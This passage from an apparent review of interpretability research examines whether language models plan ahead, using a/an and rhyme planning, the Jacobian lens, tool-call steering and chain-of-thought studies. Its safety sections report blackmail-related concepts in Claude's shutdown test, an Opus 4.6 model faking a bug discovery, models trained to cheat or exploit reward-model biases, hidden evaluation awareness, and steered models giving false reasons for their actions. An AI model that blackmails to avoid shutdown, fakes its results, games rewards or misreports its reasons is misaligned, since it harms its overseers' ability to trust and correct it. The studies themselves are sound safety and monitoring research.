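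Some couplets did show more local planning. In a minority of the circuits, a feature for a specific word, such as "night", was active before the model wrote "in the". Hanna and Ameisen boosted such features while models continued sentences from children's stories. One continuation changed from "saw a cat and started to follow it" to "saw a cat in the night". Boosting the feature for "dream" produced phrases such as "a recurring dream". But even in the 14B model, only about 10% of attempts produced text that made sense, contained the word and adapted the preceding words to it. Stronger boosts could force the word into places where it didn't fit.

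### Planning and improvising in the same program

Planning is more useful when a model writes computer code, because an early choice can rule out a correct solution. Nainani and colleagues applied their test for planning to 60 short Python tasks that the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B solves. The model has 26 layers with about 16,000 features each, so testing every feature at each of 100 tokens would take more than 40 million experiments per prompt. They therefore kept only the features that explain most of the next-token prediction, selected those that promote a later word, and suppressed these in groups of about 50.

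The test classified 13 tasks as planned and 11 as improvised, and left the other 36 unclassified. Nainani and colleagues found no rule for which strategy the model uses, and the model could switch strategies from one token to the next. One planned case closely resembles the choice of "an". The task was to form the largest possible number from a list of digits, and the model began its program with "digits" because it was about to write "sort". When the researchers suppressed the features for "sort", the program began with a different variable, never sorted the list and failed its tests.

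Another case shows why the reported location of a plan needs checking. The model had to compute a tetrahedral number, using a formula that contains (n+2). Nainani and colleagues trace the plan for the "2" to a first-layer feature at the word "find", near the start of the prompt. Judging by the standard opening of these prompts, "find" comes before any mention of tetrahedral numbers. A transformer's state at one word can't depend on later words, so its state at "find" could not contain a plan for that formula. Suppressing the feature did change the program, but perhaps by disturbing something the model used later.

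The base model, which has had no instruction tuning, solved all 11 improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. Nainani and colleagues infer that instruction tuning refines planning without creating it. There are few tasks, though, and the planned ones may be harder.

The base model's failure on the tetrahedral task is more informative. The model had features for the "2" in the correct formula but also for a minus sign from a wrong one, and it followed the wrong one. Suppressing the minus-sign features made it write the correct formula. This is a small example of removing a bad plan so that a good one takes over, which a safety intervention would have to do. It worked because the good plan was already there. On the digit-list task, the base model had no plan to sort, so suppression could not have uncovered one.

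### Information about several possible futures

If suppressing one plan lets another take over, it would help to know which alternatives a model holds. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, studied this in small transformers that they trained on an artificial grammar and on finding paths through graphs. They compressed all the model's internal states for a prompt into a single code, A, and its state at a later output token into another code, B. They then calculated the mutual information between the two:

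I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) · log[ p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b)) ]

This is zero if knowing one code gives you no information about the other, and it grows as the codes become more closely related. It avoids training a probe to predict the answer, because the probe could learn to work out the answer itself.

How far ahead the information reached depended on the task. In the grammar task, it fell to about a fifth of its initial value within ten tokens, while in path-finding it remained high for later steps. On the shorter paths, the prompt's states contained more information about the second intermediate point than about the first, as one would expect if the model worked backwards from the goal.

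Each graph had two correct paths and a decoy, which shared no intermediate points. When a model had written one correct path, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compared how much information its earlier states contained about the other correct path and about the decoy. Depending on the training method, the ratio was 6.3 or 7.6 for short paths, but only 1.5 or 1.8 for longer ones. The models therefore retained some information about a correct answer they didn't give.

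That does not mean they considered giving it. Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, points out that a model's state can reveal an unchosen path because it encodes the graph's structure, even if the model never considered that path. In another setting, Sion tested matched pairs of problems that differed in which unchosen option led onwards. A decoder identified the right option 52.1% of the time, indistinguishable from guessing. Sion does not take this as proof that the model lacked such representations. Neither study changed an alternative to see whether the model's choice changed with it.

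The same gap affects the broader claim that models plan features of their whole response before writing it. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained small probes on models' internal states from before the response began. The probes predicted the length of the response, the number of reasoning steps, the animal in a story, the answer to a multiple-choice question, whether an answer would be correct, and whether the model would judge a statement accurately. They still beat chance on datasets they hadn't been trained on. Dong and colleagues call this planning, but leave open whether the representations influence the response.

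Hanna and Ameisen's experiment with story animals was a direct reply to this work. Replacing the state that the probe had read rarely produced the other animal. They add that the text before the animal was usually generic. A "small, curious fox" could as easily have been a small, curious rabbit, so the model did not need to prepare for a fox. Several of the other attributes that Dong and colleagues studied may have similarly simple explanations. A request for an essay predicts a long response, and a difficult question predicts a wrong answer, whether or not the model has planned either.

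### From two words to a hidden goal

The experiments on "a" and "an" show that changing a representation of a later word can change the words before it, through identifiable steps, which is useful for safety. But the researchers knew which noun was coming and used it to find the features. The description also fixed the noun, so the model had little to decide. A model working towards a secret goal may never write a word that names the goal. Hanna and Ameisen suggest tracing backwards from a broader action, such as refusing a request or making a particular suggestion. This would first require finding an internal direction that represents the action, and there has been little work on that.

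The results also suggest that planning develops piecemeal, with separate mechanisms for different tasks. Finding how a model chooses "an" does not reveal how it plans a rhyme, let alone how it might plan to deceive someone. Researchers may need to search for each kind of plan separately.

Plans that matter for safety would probably also involve more steps. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, measured how many steps models can plan without writing anything down. In their test, a graph has several equally long branches from a centre, and the model must immediately name the first point on the branch that ends at a given target. A small transformer learned to plan three steps, and fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B managed five. GPT-5.4 reached seven with only a few examples in the prompt. A model passes at a given number of steps if it does detectably better than guessing.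 Newer models can solve much harder mathematics problems without written working, so seven may already be too low for them.

When models can write out their reasoning, they seem to hold only part of their plan internally. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, probed models' internal states as the models counted digits to decide whether a total was odd or even. The probe's accuracy at predicting the answer stayed near chance until the model had counted the last digit, then rose to over 90%. In a case like this, there is no early plan for the answer that an intervention could target. Changing the internal state partway through would affect the next step, but the model might recover by using the text it had already written.

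How far ahead models plan could change with training. Hanna and Ameisen suspect that ordinary text prediction does little to encourage planning, because the training text supplies the correct "an" even when the model would have written "a". Reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs makes it continue from its mistakes, which may reward planning further ahead. If so, a planning site that researchers find before such training may no longer be the right one to target afterwards.

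## A shared workspace in Claude that holds what the model is reasoning about

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) report in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that Claude models hold a small set of unspoken concepts in a common format, which many of their internal computations use. This suggests something more general than a separate mechanism for each kind of plan. The researchers compare it to the global workspace, a theory from neuroscience which holds that most of the brain's work happens in specialised processes outside awareness, and that people can report and reason with only the small share of information that the brain broadcasts to all of these processes. They take no position on whether Claude experiences anything.

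### How the Jacobian lens works

The researchers found these concepts with a tool they call the Jacobian lens. It refines the logit lens, an older method that takes a middle layer's internal state and applies the step that normally turns the last layer's state into word probabilities. The logit lens works well in late layers, but its output in earlier layers is mostly noise because those layers represent information differently.

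To correct for this, the Jacobian lens estimates how a state at a middle layer affects the final layer. Suppose someone changes the residual stream h at layer ℓ and position t by a tiny amount. The change passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final state at that position and at every later one. For a small enough change, the shift is proportional to it, and a matrix of partial derivatives, the Jacobian, gives the proportions. Gurnee and colleagues compute this matrix on 1,000 passages of ordinary text, each 128 tokens long. They average over the passages, over all positions t, and over all positions t′ from t onwards:

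J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

To read a new state, they multiply it by J_ℓ and apply the model's usual output step, where W_U is the matrix that gives every token a score:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ · h))

The result is a ranked list of tokens. A Jacobian computed on a single passage would largely reflect how the model uses a concept in that passage. Averaging across passages picks out words that the state makes the model more likely to say in general, now or later, so a word can rank highly even when the model isn't about to write it.

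A method that predicts a model's output better can be worse at showing the steps that lead to it. The tuned lens, another refinement of the logit lens, is trained to match the model's final prediction. On a question whose answer was "red", it ranked "red" first from the start of the middle layers, while the Jacobian lens showed the intermediate step, "Mars", before "red". Interventions along the tuned lens's directions also changed the model's answers less often than interventions along the Jacobian lens's directions.

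The lens can write as well as read, because each row of W_U · J_ℓ is a vector for one token. To exchange "spider" for "ant", the researchers measure how much of each vector a state contains and swap the two amounts. With the two vectors as the columns of V, and V⁺ as its pseudoinverse:

c = V⁺ · h

h_new = h + V · (c with its two entries swapped − c)

The rest of the state stays as it was.

Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of states that a few of these vectors, usually no more than 25, can produce when added together with positive weights. Without a limit on their number, the vectors could describe any state, because a vocabulary has more tokens than a state has dimensions. The J-space isn't a separate compartment of the model. In Sonnet 4.5, about 25 vectors are typically active at a position, and they never account for more than 10% of the variance in the model's states.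 Meaningful content appears about 38% of the way through the layers and gives way to representations of the next word at about 92%.

A set of 25 vectors represents fewer than 25 separate ideas, since many of the vectors correspond to aspects of the same thing. When Sonnet 4.5 read a long list of unrelated words, only about six of the words ranked in the top 25 at any moment, and only one or two did at a single layer.

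### Changing a concept partway through the reasoning

The main causal tests use questions with an unstated middle step. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answers "8". "Spider" ranks highly in the middle layers, though it appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant", the answer became "6". Across 50 such questions, swaps produced the answer implied by the new concept 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

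Swapping the middle step took effect about 17 percent earlier than swapping the answer. If the "spider" vector had contained some of the answer "8", and the swap had changed the answer directly, both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

Another experiment compared the J-space with the rest of the state. For each middle step, the researchers built a vector without using the lens, by averaging the model's states over prompts that implied the same concept. The J-space part of this vector typically explained 10% to 15% of its variance. Swapping that part alone changed the answer in 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the much larger remainder changed it in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers held the relevant J-space amounts at their original values. A small part of the state therefore has most of the effect on the answer, and a probe trained on the whole state could easily rely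 on the rest.

Two tests come closer to planning. In one, the researchers showed Sonnet 4.5 a record of choices between A and B, the last of which was A, and told it that the last outcome had made it happy or sad. They asked it to consider whether to repeat or switch, then answer with one letter. At the end of the prompt, the lens ranked words like "repeat" highly if the outcome was happy and words like "switch" highly if it was sad. Swapping these concepts flipped the answer in both directions, so the model represented its decision in general terms before turning it into a letter.

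The other test used a couplet. After "The soldier marched into the night," the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight", and the lens showed "fight" at the start of that line. Swapping "fight" for "light" changed the ending to "morning light". The word before the rhyme also changed, as backward planning requires. But the swap was applied at every token position, so unlike the interventions at the newline, it doesn't show where in the text the plan is located. The "light" vector may also have promoted "morning" directly, since the two words often occur together. Hanna and Ameisen tested for that kind of shortcut in their work on "a" and "an".

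Many computations can use the same J-space concept. The same edit, swapping "France" for "China", changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 such swaps succeeded, including 42 of 48 for countries and 0 of 48 for numbers. Failures were most common where the original concept was only weakly present.

Other computations bypass the J-space. When Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space, the model said the language was French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language. It still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. The model also counts characters to decide where to break a line. That count stays out of the J-space unless a question requires it, and swapping numbers there doesn't move the line break.

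Finally, the researchers removed the ten most active vectors at every position, except those for words the model was likely to output next. When they did this across the widest range of layers, accuracy on the two-step questions fell to nearly zero. The model still did almost as well at answering multiple-choice questions, judging sentiment and finding answers in a passage. Its summaries, translations and sonnets became worse than those of the smaller, unmodified Haiku 4.5. Performance on mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps, so Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, overstates the effect when it describes Claude as having lost its "higher-order cognitive functions".

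### A partial replication in Qwen

Anthropic invited outside experts to respond and published their replies as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). One of the experts, Neel Nanda, leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind. He, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model.

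Nanda reports that the core claims held up, and he is convinced that models keep intermediate results in some kind of working memory. However, swapping concepts had a weak but positive effect on what Qwen reported, and the boundaries between groups of layers were less clear than in Claude. The experiments on multilingual prompts worked, but those on poetry and arithmetic failed. Nanda says this could be due to mistakes in the replication or to the weaker model.

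On questions that require an intermediate step, swapping that step had some effect in Qwen, but swapping the answer always worked better. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and used pairs with closely related representations, such as France and Paris. Without tests on harder questions, the Qwen results can't show that the intervention changed the model's reasoning rather than just its answer. The failure on poetry matters most for planning, because Claude remains the only model in which a J-space swap has changed a planned rhyme.

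Nanda thinks the lens approximates the model's real working memory, and expects its errors to do more harm in interventions than in reading. Subtracting a vector may remove only part of a concept, and subtracting more to compensate also amplifies the vector's errors. He recommends the lens for generating hypotheses about strange behaviour, but considers it less useful for confirming them and expects it to miss things and raise false alarms. Trying it on a new model at least requires little data, since his team used only 25 passages.

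### Unspoken concepts in safety tests

In one of Anthropic's safety tests, a model with access to a company's email finds evidence of an executive's affair and learns that the same executive will shut it down later that day. Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to Sonnet 4.5 as it read the emails, before it had written anything. At the emails about the affair, the top words included "leverage" and "black", the first part of "blackmail". At the shutdown announcement, they included "threat" and "survival". Just before the model's turn, they included "leverage" and "threatening".

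Sonnet 4.5 attempted blackmail in none of 180 ordinary runs, even though these words look like a plan taking shape. They may show only that the model had recognised the opportunity, which it would also have to do to turn it down. The lens lists concepts without showing how they relate, so "leverage" could be something the model is considering or something it has decided against. A monitor that flagged these words would have raised an alarm in runs where the model did not attempt blackmail.

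"Fake" and "fictional" also appeared early in the prompt, which suggests that the model had noticed the scenario was staged. To test whether this affected its behaviour, the researchers removed the vectors for 28 such tokens at every position throughout the middle layers. The model then called the scenario a test in its written reasoning in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs (7%).

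Nanda considers this result confounded. Removing these vectors makes the model less likely to write that it is in a test, and what it writes early in its reasoning affects what it does later. The intervention may have worked by changing this text rather than an unspoken belief. He still expects some real effect, because there was no blackmail even in the roughly 52 ordinary runs where the model didn't mention a test. At a rate of 7%, there would have been three or four attempts on average. This is suggestive, though all the runs used the same six prompts.

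This intervention made the model behave worse, so it isn't a way to stop blackmail. It could still help evaluators estimate what a model would do if it believed a scenario was real.

During an audit of Opus 4.6 before its release, the model failed to find a bug in some code, so it decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. In the lens's output, "panic" ranked highly at the comma where the model changed its approach, and "fake" ranked highly at the verb "add", before the model had written any words about deception.

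The researchers also examined two models that colleagues had trained to misbehave. In one, which had learned to cheat on coding tasks, words such as "fake" and "secretly" appeared at the start of its answers to 40 ordinary coding requests, but they almost never appeared in a comparison model. The other had learned to exploit supposed biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among its top 25 words even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?"

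These words point to a lasting disposition rather than a plan for the current answer, so removing them before the model does a sum would not prevent any particular action. Nanda adds that such training can make a model represent its narrow subject constantly. A model that became misaligned in ordinary training might be harder to detect.

### Training a model to state its principles

Gurnee and colleagues also used the J-space to predict the effect of a new kind of training. If a model reasons with concepts it could put into words, teaching it to state certain principles when asked might lead it to use those principles even when it isn't asked about them.

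They had Haiku 4.5 begin 10,000 tasks, stopped it at a random turn in each, and added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" To produce the answers, they gave Haiku 4.5 twenty principles from Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave, and asked it to apply the relevant ones in its own words. They then removed the principles and trained the model only on these answers. The training included no examples of better behaviour on the tasks.

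The researchers tested the trained model without asking it to reflect. The first test used 27 transcripts in which an agent had planted a bug, and the model had to report on the work so far. The second used 100 role-plays in which the model's instructions contained a hidden order to deceive the user. An AI grader scored the responses from 0 for open disclosure to 1 for full deception. The researchers then removed the vectors for words such as "ethical" and "honestly" (176 in the first test and 63 in the second) and repeated the tests.

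| Test | Original model | Original, vectors removed | Trained model | Trained, vectors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting on a planted bug | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Role-play with an order to deceive | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

In the first test, nearly all the improvement depended on these vectors. The second result is less clear, because removing the vectors also made the original model more deceptive. Nanda thinks several theories of how models work could have motivated the same experiment, so he considers it little evidence for the J-space in particular.

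This is the paper's most promising result as an intervention, because the change lasts and the model behaves better. But the researchers didn't choose which weights to change based on where anything was located in the model. They fine-tuned the model on text, then used the lens to help explain the improvement.

### Audits with descriptions in ordinary language

A list of words can't show whether the model is making a threat or has noticed one. Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic researchers used to edit the description of a planned rhyme, can express this difference because they turn an internal state into sentences. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used them to look for evaluation awareness that Opus 4.6 did not put into words. They took descriptions at 50 random tokens of each response and counted the response as aware if any description indicated that the model believed it was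 being tested.

By this measure, the model showed awareness of being tested in more than 5% of its responses on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, it never mentioned being tested. The measure also flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were about designing evaluations.

Nobody can observe what the model believes, so the researchers checked whether the measure moved as expected. It rose when they steered the model towards representing a test and fell when they steered it away. Rewriting the prompts to look more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged. The researchers use it to compare evaluations, not as an estimate of how strongly the model believes it is in a test. In the blackmail test, the measure was lower than the share of responses that openly mentioned a test, because 50 tokens are a small sample of a long response.

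The Jacobian lens gives broadly similar readings. A simple score based on "fictional" and "simulation" separated the positions the autoencoder had flagged from the others with an AUC of 0.853, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

In another experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed what the model represented about its reward. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt included a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description at the formula's closing bracket, and converted the difference between the two versions into a steering vector. Adding this vector at that single token made odd answers much more common, and had a larger effect than adding a random vector.

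The edit didn't mention odd numbers or any particular answer, so the model seems to have inferred its answer from a changed representation of the situation. In the couplet experiment, by contrast, the edited description contained the new rhyme word. But the researchers intervened at the point in the prompt where the reward was stated, so rewriting the prompt might have had the same effect, as with steering at the last word of a poem's first line. The experiment doesn't show that anyone could find and reverse a goal the model had acquired in training.

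The auditing game involved a goal of that kind. Its target was a version of Haiku 3.5 trained on invented documents about 52 biases that reward models supposedly share, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate. Further training had taught it to exploit most of these biases and hide that it was doing so. An AI agent had to find out why the model behaved oddly, and succeeded only if it established that the model knew it was exploiting the biases. Among agents with no access to the training data, under 3% succeeded without the autoencoder and 12% to 15% with it.

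In a typical success, the agent obtained a recipe containing chocolate and then found a description of this as a known bias of reward models. The choice of layer mattered even for reading. An autoencoder trained on a layer just before the middle of the model showed the connection to reward models, while one trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through showed only individual biases. Agents that could search the invented documents did well without any autoencoder.

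The tool therefore helps with a hard diagnosis but still fails most of the time, and the fix for a problem it finds may lie elsewhere, such as in the training data. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions showed the model treating the user as a Russian speaker before the message gave any good reason to. This led the researchers to faulty training examples, with prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language. Steering the model away from "Russian" would treat one symptom without correcting the examples that caused it.

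### Whether a general workspace is a better target

A general workspace is clearly more useful for finding plans than a site that handles only one kind of plan. Patching a rhyme requires two prompts and knowing in advance which rhyme each should produce. The Jacobian lens requires neither, and it can reveal a concept nobody thought to look for. Wentworth's retargeting proposal also required a way to write a new goal in the model's own concepts, and the J-space contains a set of concepts that later computations have been shown to use. But no one has found a place in the J-space that a planner gets its goal from. A word there could name a goal, a passing subgoal or something the model is trying to avoid.

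The same generality makes the J-space a less precise target for changing a plan. The "France" swap affected every question about the country, so removing "leverage" to prevent blackmail would probably also affect an answer about company debt. Researchers could limit the edit to certain tokens and layers, but they would first have to find which ones hold the plan. A narrow edit may also be too weak. Nanda's team found J-space phrases in Qwen meaning roughly "what does this mean". Steering against them over several tokens made the model miss puns, but steering at any single position had no effect.

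Some plans may not pass through the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a harmful behaviour could become automatic if training reinforced it enough, much as continuing a Spanish text is automatic. The lens could also miss a plan whose main concept has no single-token name.

Removing a concept can have the opposite of the intended effect. The researchers tested Sonnet 4.5 on 63 sentences that hinted at something without naming it. For a sentence about a trip with croissants and the Louvre, they asked the model to name either the country described or a different one. Removing "France" from the later workspace layers made the model less likely to say "France" in both cases. Removing it from the earlier layers hardly affected the model's ability to name the country described, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when asked for a different one. The model apparently needs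 the concept in those earlier layers to avoid saying it. If the same is true of blackmail, removing that concept from the earlier layers could weaken the model's ability to refuse.

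## Tool calls, answers and lies settled before the model starts to write

A model computes the first word of its response from its internal state at the last token of the prompt. If it has already chosen an action or an answer by then, that token is an obvious place to look for the choice, and researchers can read the state there before the model has written anything. But as the model writes, it can still attend to the rest of the prompt and to its own earlier output, so a choice that a probe can read at the last token may still change.

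### Reading a tool call before the reasoning begins

An AI agent acts by calling tools, such as a web search or a program that books flights. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) asked whether reasoning models decide to call a tool before they start their chain of thought or while they write it. They tested two open reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on two sets of requests, When2Call and BFCL. Some requests needed a tool, and for others the available tools could not help.

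Linear probes on a model's internal state just before the first word of reasoning predicted whether the model would call a tool. The AUC was above 0.9 for both models on both sets, and above 0.95 in three of the four cases. The predictions became less accurate about 5% of the way through the reasoning, but were nearly perfect by the end. The early prediction matched the final one more than 80% of the time.

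A probe could perform this well without detecting a choice. If someone asks for a song and the only tool sets the volume, most competent models won't call it, so a probe that detects the mismatch between the request and the tool will also predict the action. Bush's probes on the Craftax agent had the same weakness. Esakkiraja and colleagues don't report how well the text of the request alone predicts the action.

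They also computed a steering vector by contrasting the model's states before reasoning in cases with and without a tool call. They added or subtracted this vector while the model read the prompt and wrote its response. The table shows for how many of 100 requests the strongest steering reversed the model's decision whether to call a tool.

| Model and requests | Calls prevented | Calls induced |
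|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning off, When2Call | 18% | 29% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning off, BFCL | 20% | 27% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

The paper's abstract gives the range as 7% to 79%. A vector from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed no actions, so the effect depends on the vector's direction.

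This is causal evidence that the direction affects the action, but it doesn't show that the action is settled at the last prompt token, because the vector was applied at every token. Comparing Qwen3-4B's two modes suggests that it isn't. If the action were settled first and the reasoning only justified it, steering should work about as well with reasoning switched off, but on When2Call it worked less than half as often. With reasoning on, the vector is applied at hundreds more tokens, and the steered text becomes input for later tokens. The written reasoning is probably part of how steering changes the action.

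### Reasons that follow the action

In one test, the user asked Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool was for setting the volume. Without steering, the model wrote that it couldn't play music. With steering, it still wrote that the tool didn't fit the request, but concluded that it should set the volume to 100.

Esakkiraja and colleagues had two other models, GPT 5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, compare steered and unsteered responses and sort the differences into six categories. On When2Call, the two judges agreed on a category for 58 of the cases where steering made Qwen3-4B call a tool. In 53 of these, the model invented support for the call, such as a default value or a wish the user hadn't expressed. In the other five, it mentioned an obstacle and dismissed it. On BFCL, these two categories covered 37 of 38 cases.

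When steering instead prevented a call, Qwen3-4B mostly hesitated for longer on When2Call, in 18 of the 27 reversals on which the judges agreed. When a user wanted a unisex salon in Pleasanton, the steered model expressed doubt about whether the city's name needed a state, wrote nearly three times as much, and then asked for more details. GLM-Z1-9B visibly wavered in 24 of 39 reversals on BFCL. A reader could have noticed that something was wrong with these responses, but not what had caused it. The smooth justifications for induced calls are more worrying for monitoring, because they give a plausible but false account of why the model acted.

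Esakkiraja and colleagues suggest, as a remedy for future work, penalising a model during reinforcement learning when a probe can predict its action too confidently before it reasons. The penalty might make the reasoning matter more, but it might also teach the model to represent the action in a form that the probe misses.

### Answers formed early and answers worked out in writing

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) studied answers instead of actions. It tested five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, which were trained to follow instructions but not specially trained to reason. The models answered four kinds of yes-or-no question, such as whether a sentence about a soldier with an iPhone at Iwo Jima contains an anachronism.

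The prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the probes read the model's internal state at the colon. For questions about anachronisms, social norms and sports, the probes predicted the final answer with an AUC above 0.9 in 14 of 15 cases. For logic puzzles, the AUC was only 0.69 to 0.88. Written reasoning helped most on the logic puzzles, where it raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 65.4% to 89.6%. When a model needs to write to find the answer, its state before writing contains less information about that answer for a probe to detect.

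Cox and colleagues then replaced the models' reasoning with an ellipsis. In 18 of 20 combinations of model and task, at most 20% of the answers changed, so the models usually didn't need their written reasoning. But when the researchers replaced the reasoning with an argument for the wrong answer, between 52% and 78% of the answers about anachronisms changed, so a model can form an answer early and still change it.

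They also steered along the probe's direction at every token after the prompt. This changed more answers than steering with random vectors of the same length, especially in the two largest models. Some steered models invented a premise, such as that Lionel Messi plays basketball. Others stated the facts correctly and ignored them, as when a model noted that limes were the cheapest fruit and then called that statement implausible. Cox and colleagues take the invented premises as a sign that the models could still reason under steering. But in a sample of 200 changed answers, the judge model classed 108 as having both false premises and a conclusion that didn't follow from them. Only 47 used false premises that supported the answer, and 40 ignored true premises.

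The steering began after the prompt, so it did not change the state from which the probe had read the answer. Cox and colleagues acknowledge that the steering may partly have pushed the final token towards "yes" or "no". Stopping the steering just before the model states its answer would test this, but they leave that experiment to others.

Cox and colleagues got a different result from GPT-OSS 20B, an open OpenAI model trained to reason. Its early answers were much harder to read, except on anachronisms, where the AUC still exceeded 0.9. Steering had a negligible effect on every task, including anachronisms, compared with random vectors. They suggest that such models work out their answers mostly in the chain of thought, and that reinforcement learning makes the answer depend more on what the model has written.

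If so, the state before a reasoning model's first word contains at most a leaning, which the text can confirm or overturn, and an intervention there would come too early to settle the outcome. This explanation fits the finding that steering affects Qwen3-4B more when it reasons, but the evidence comes mainly from one model. Tool calls in Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, which were also trained to reason, did respond to steering, though those experiments also steered throughout the response. Steering may also have failed because of the method. GPT-OSS 20B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its MLPs, and Esakkiraja and colleagues left it out of their steering experiments because they thought it needed a different technique.

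### Sentences that set the course of the reasoning

If a reasoning model decides while it writes, we may need to look for the decision in a sentence instead of a layer. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) searched for the sentences that most influence the final answer. They used R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model from DeepSeek, and ten hard mathematics problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem, they analysed one correct and one incorrect response, averaging 144 sentences per response.

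To measure a sentence's influence, they had the model finish the response 100 times with the sentence in place and 100 times from just before it. From the second set, they kept only the runs in which the model wrote a sentence with a different meaning. They then compared the answers:

importance = KL(answers after a different sentence ‖ answers after the original sentence)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when both sets contain the same answers in the same proportions and grows as they diverge.

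Sentences that state a plan, express doubt or backtrack had the most influence, and calculations had less. An older method, which interrupts the model after each sentence and makes it answer, ranks calculations highest. Although a calculation supplies the number the answer needs, an earlier plan has often already made that calculation almost inevitable, so the plan determines the answer.

In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. It began by counting four binary digits for each hexadecimal digit, which gives 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three. Once the model has adopted its initial approach, multiplying five by four doesn't change the answer, but a sentence that makes it check the leading digit could.

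Bogdan and colleagues also found attention heads that concentrate on a few earlier sentences, mostly plans, doubts and checks. Switching off these heads reduced accuracy more than switching off random ones. However, the attention a sentence received from these heads is only a rough guide to its influence, since the two were weakly correlated in the resampling test (average rank correlation of 0.22).

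A different sentence often led to different answers, so the model can't have fixed its answer before that point. The researchers deliberately chose problems with uncertain outcomes, so it's unclear how common this is. In Cox and colleagues' study, the models usually gave the same answers to easier questions even with no reasoning at all. For the harder problems, someone without access to the model's internals could intervene by deleting or rewriting a planning sentence, but this would fail for any plan the model doesn't write down.

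### Choosing between tools

In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied which tool a model calls, rather than the yes-or-no choice of whether to call one. For each tool, they averaged the model's state at the last prompt token over two or three requests. To switch the model from tool a to tool b, they subtracted a's average from b's and added the difference once, at that token. This makes the location of the intervention much clearer than in the experiments that steered throughout the response.

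Steering made eight models of 4 to 27 billion parameters switch to the target tool in 56% to 78% of the 210 ordered pairs of 15 tools. Without steering, the models named the target tool in at most 1% of pairs, and steering with random vectors of the same length switched the tool in no more than three pairs.

But the prompts already included the start of the call, so the next thing the model had to write was the tool's name. The main experiment steered at the last layer, where a change affects only the scores for that next token, so the intervention mostly forces a word. Four of the tools had names starting with "get", and steering could not switch any model from one of these to another, because the first token was the same. Writing the first token of the new name into the response worked for more pairs of tools than steering did.

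To find out whether the model represents the choice earlier, Wu and colleagues computed a direction u, of length 1, that only raises the score of the new tool's name. They removed this part from the steering vector d:

d_rest = d − (d·u)·u

They rescaled the remainder to its original length and steered with it. At the last layer, this switched almost no choices. In the middle layers of the three models they studied most closely, most of the switches remained. The full vector also worked better than u in the middle layers, so part of the choice is present there before the model converts it into a name. At the standard strength, though, steering worked better at the last layer than in the middle layers. As in Sokoban, the highest success rate therefore came from changing the output rather than the choice.

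Steering was less reliable with real software tools. With new wordings of the requests, it got the model to pick the intended tool in 31–53% of trials. When the list grew from 15 to 150 tools, the success rates of three models fell from 63–75% to 20–25%. In most failures, the model picked another tool whose name began with the same word. Wu and colleagues didn't test steering inside a running agent.

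Their work also shows that a correct reading doesn't necessarily reflect the model's own choice. The researchers could identify the tool a request needed by comparing the model's internal state with the average state for each tool, but a separate program given only the request's text did about as well. To separate the model's choice from the request's meaning, they shuffled the list of tools, which sometimes changed the model's answer. In Gemma 3 4B, the last-layer reading matched the answer the model gave for the same order 172 times and the answer it gave for the other order 75 times. In Qwen 3 4B, the reading matched each answer 76 times, so there was no sign that it tracked the model's choice.

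Using the reading to correct the model didn't work. On 20 airline customer-service tasks, the researchers replaced the tool each model had called with the one they read from its state. Success rates changed by −30 to +5 percentage points across five models, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

### A probe and an opening sentence

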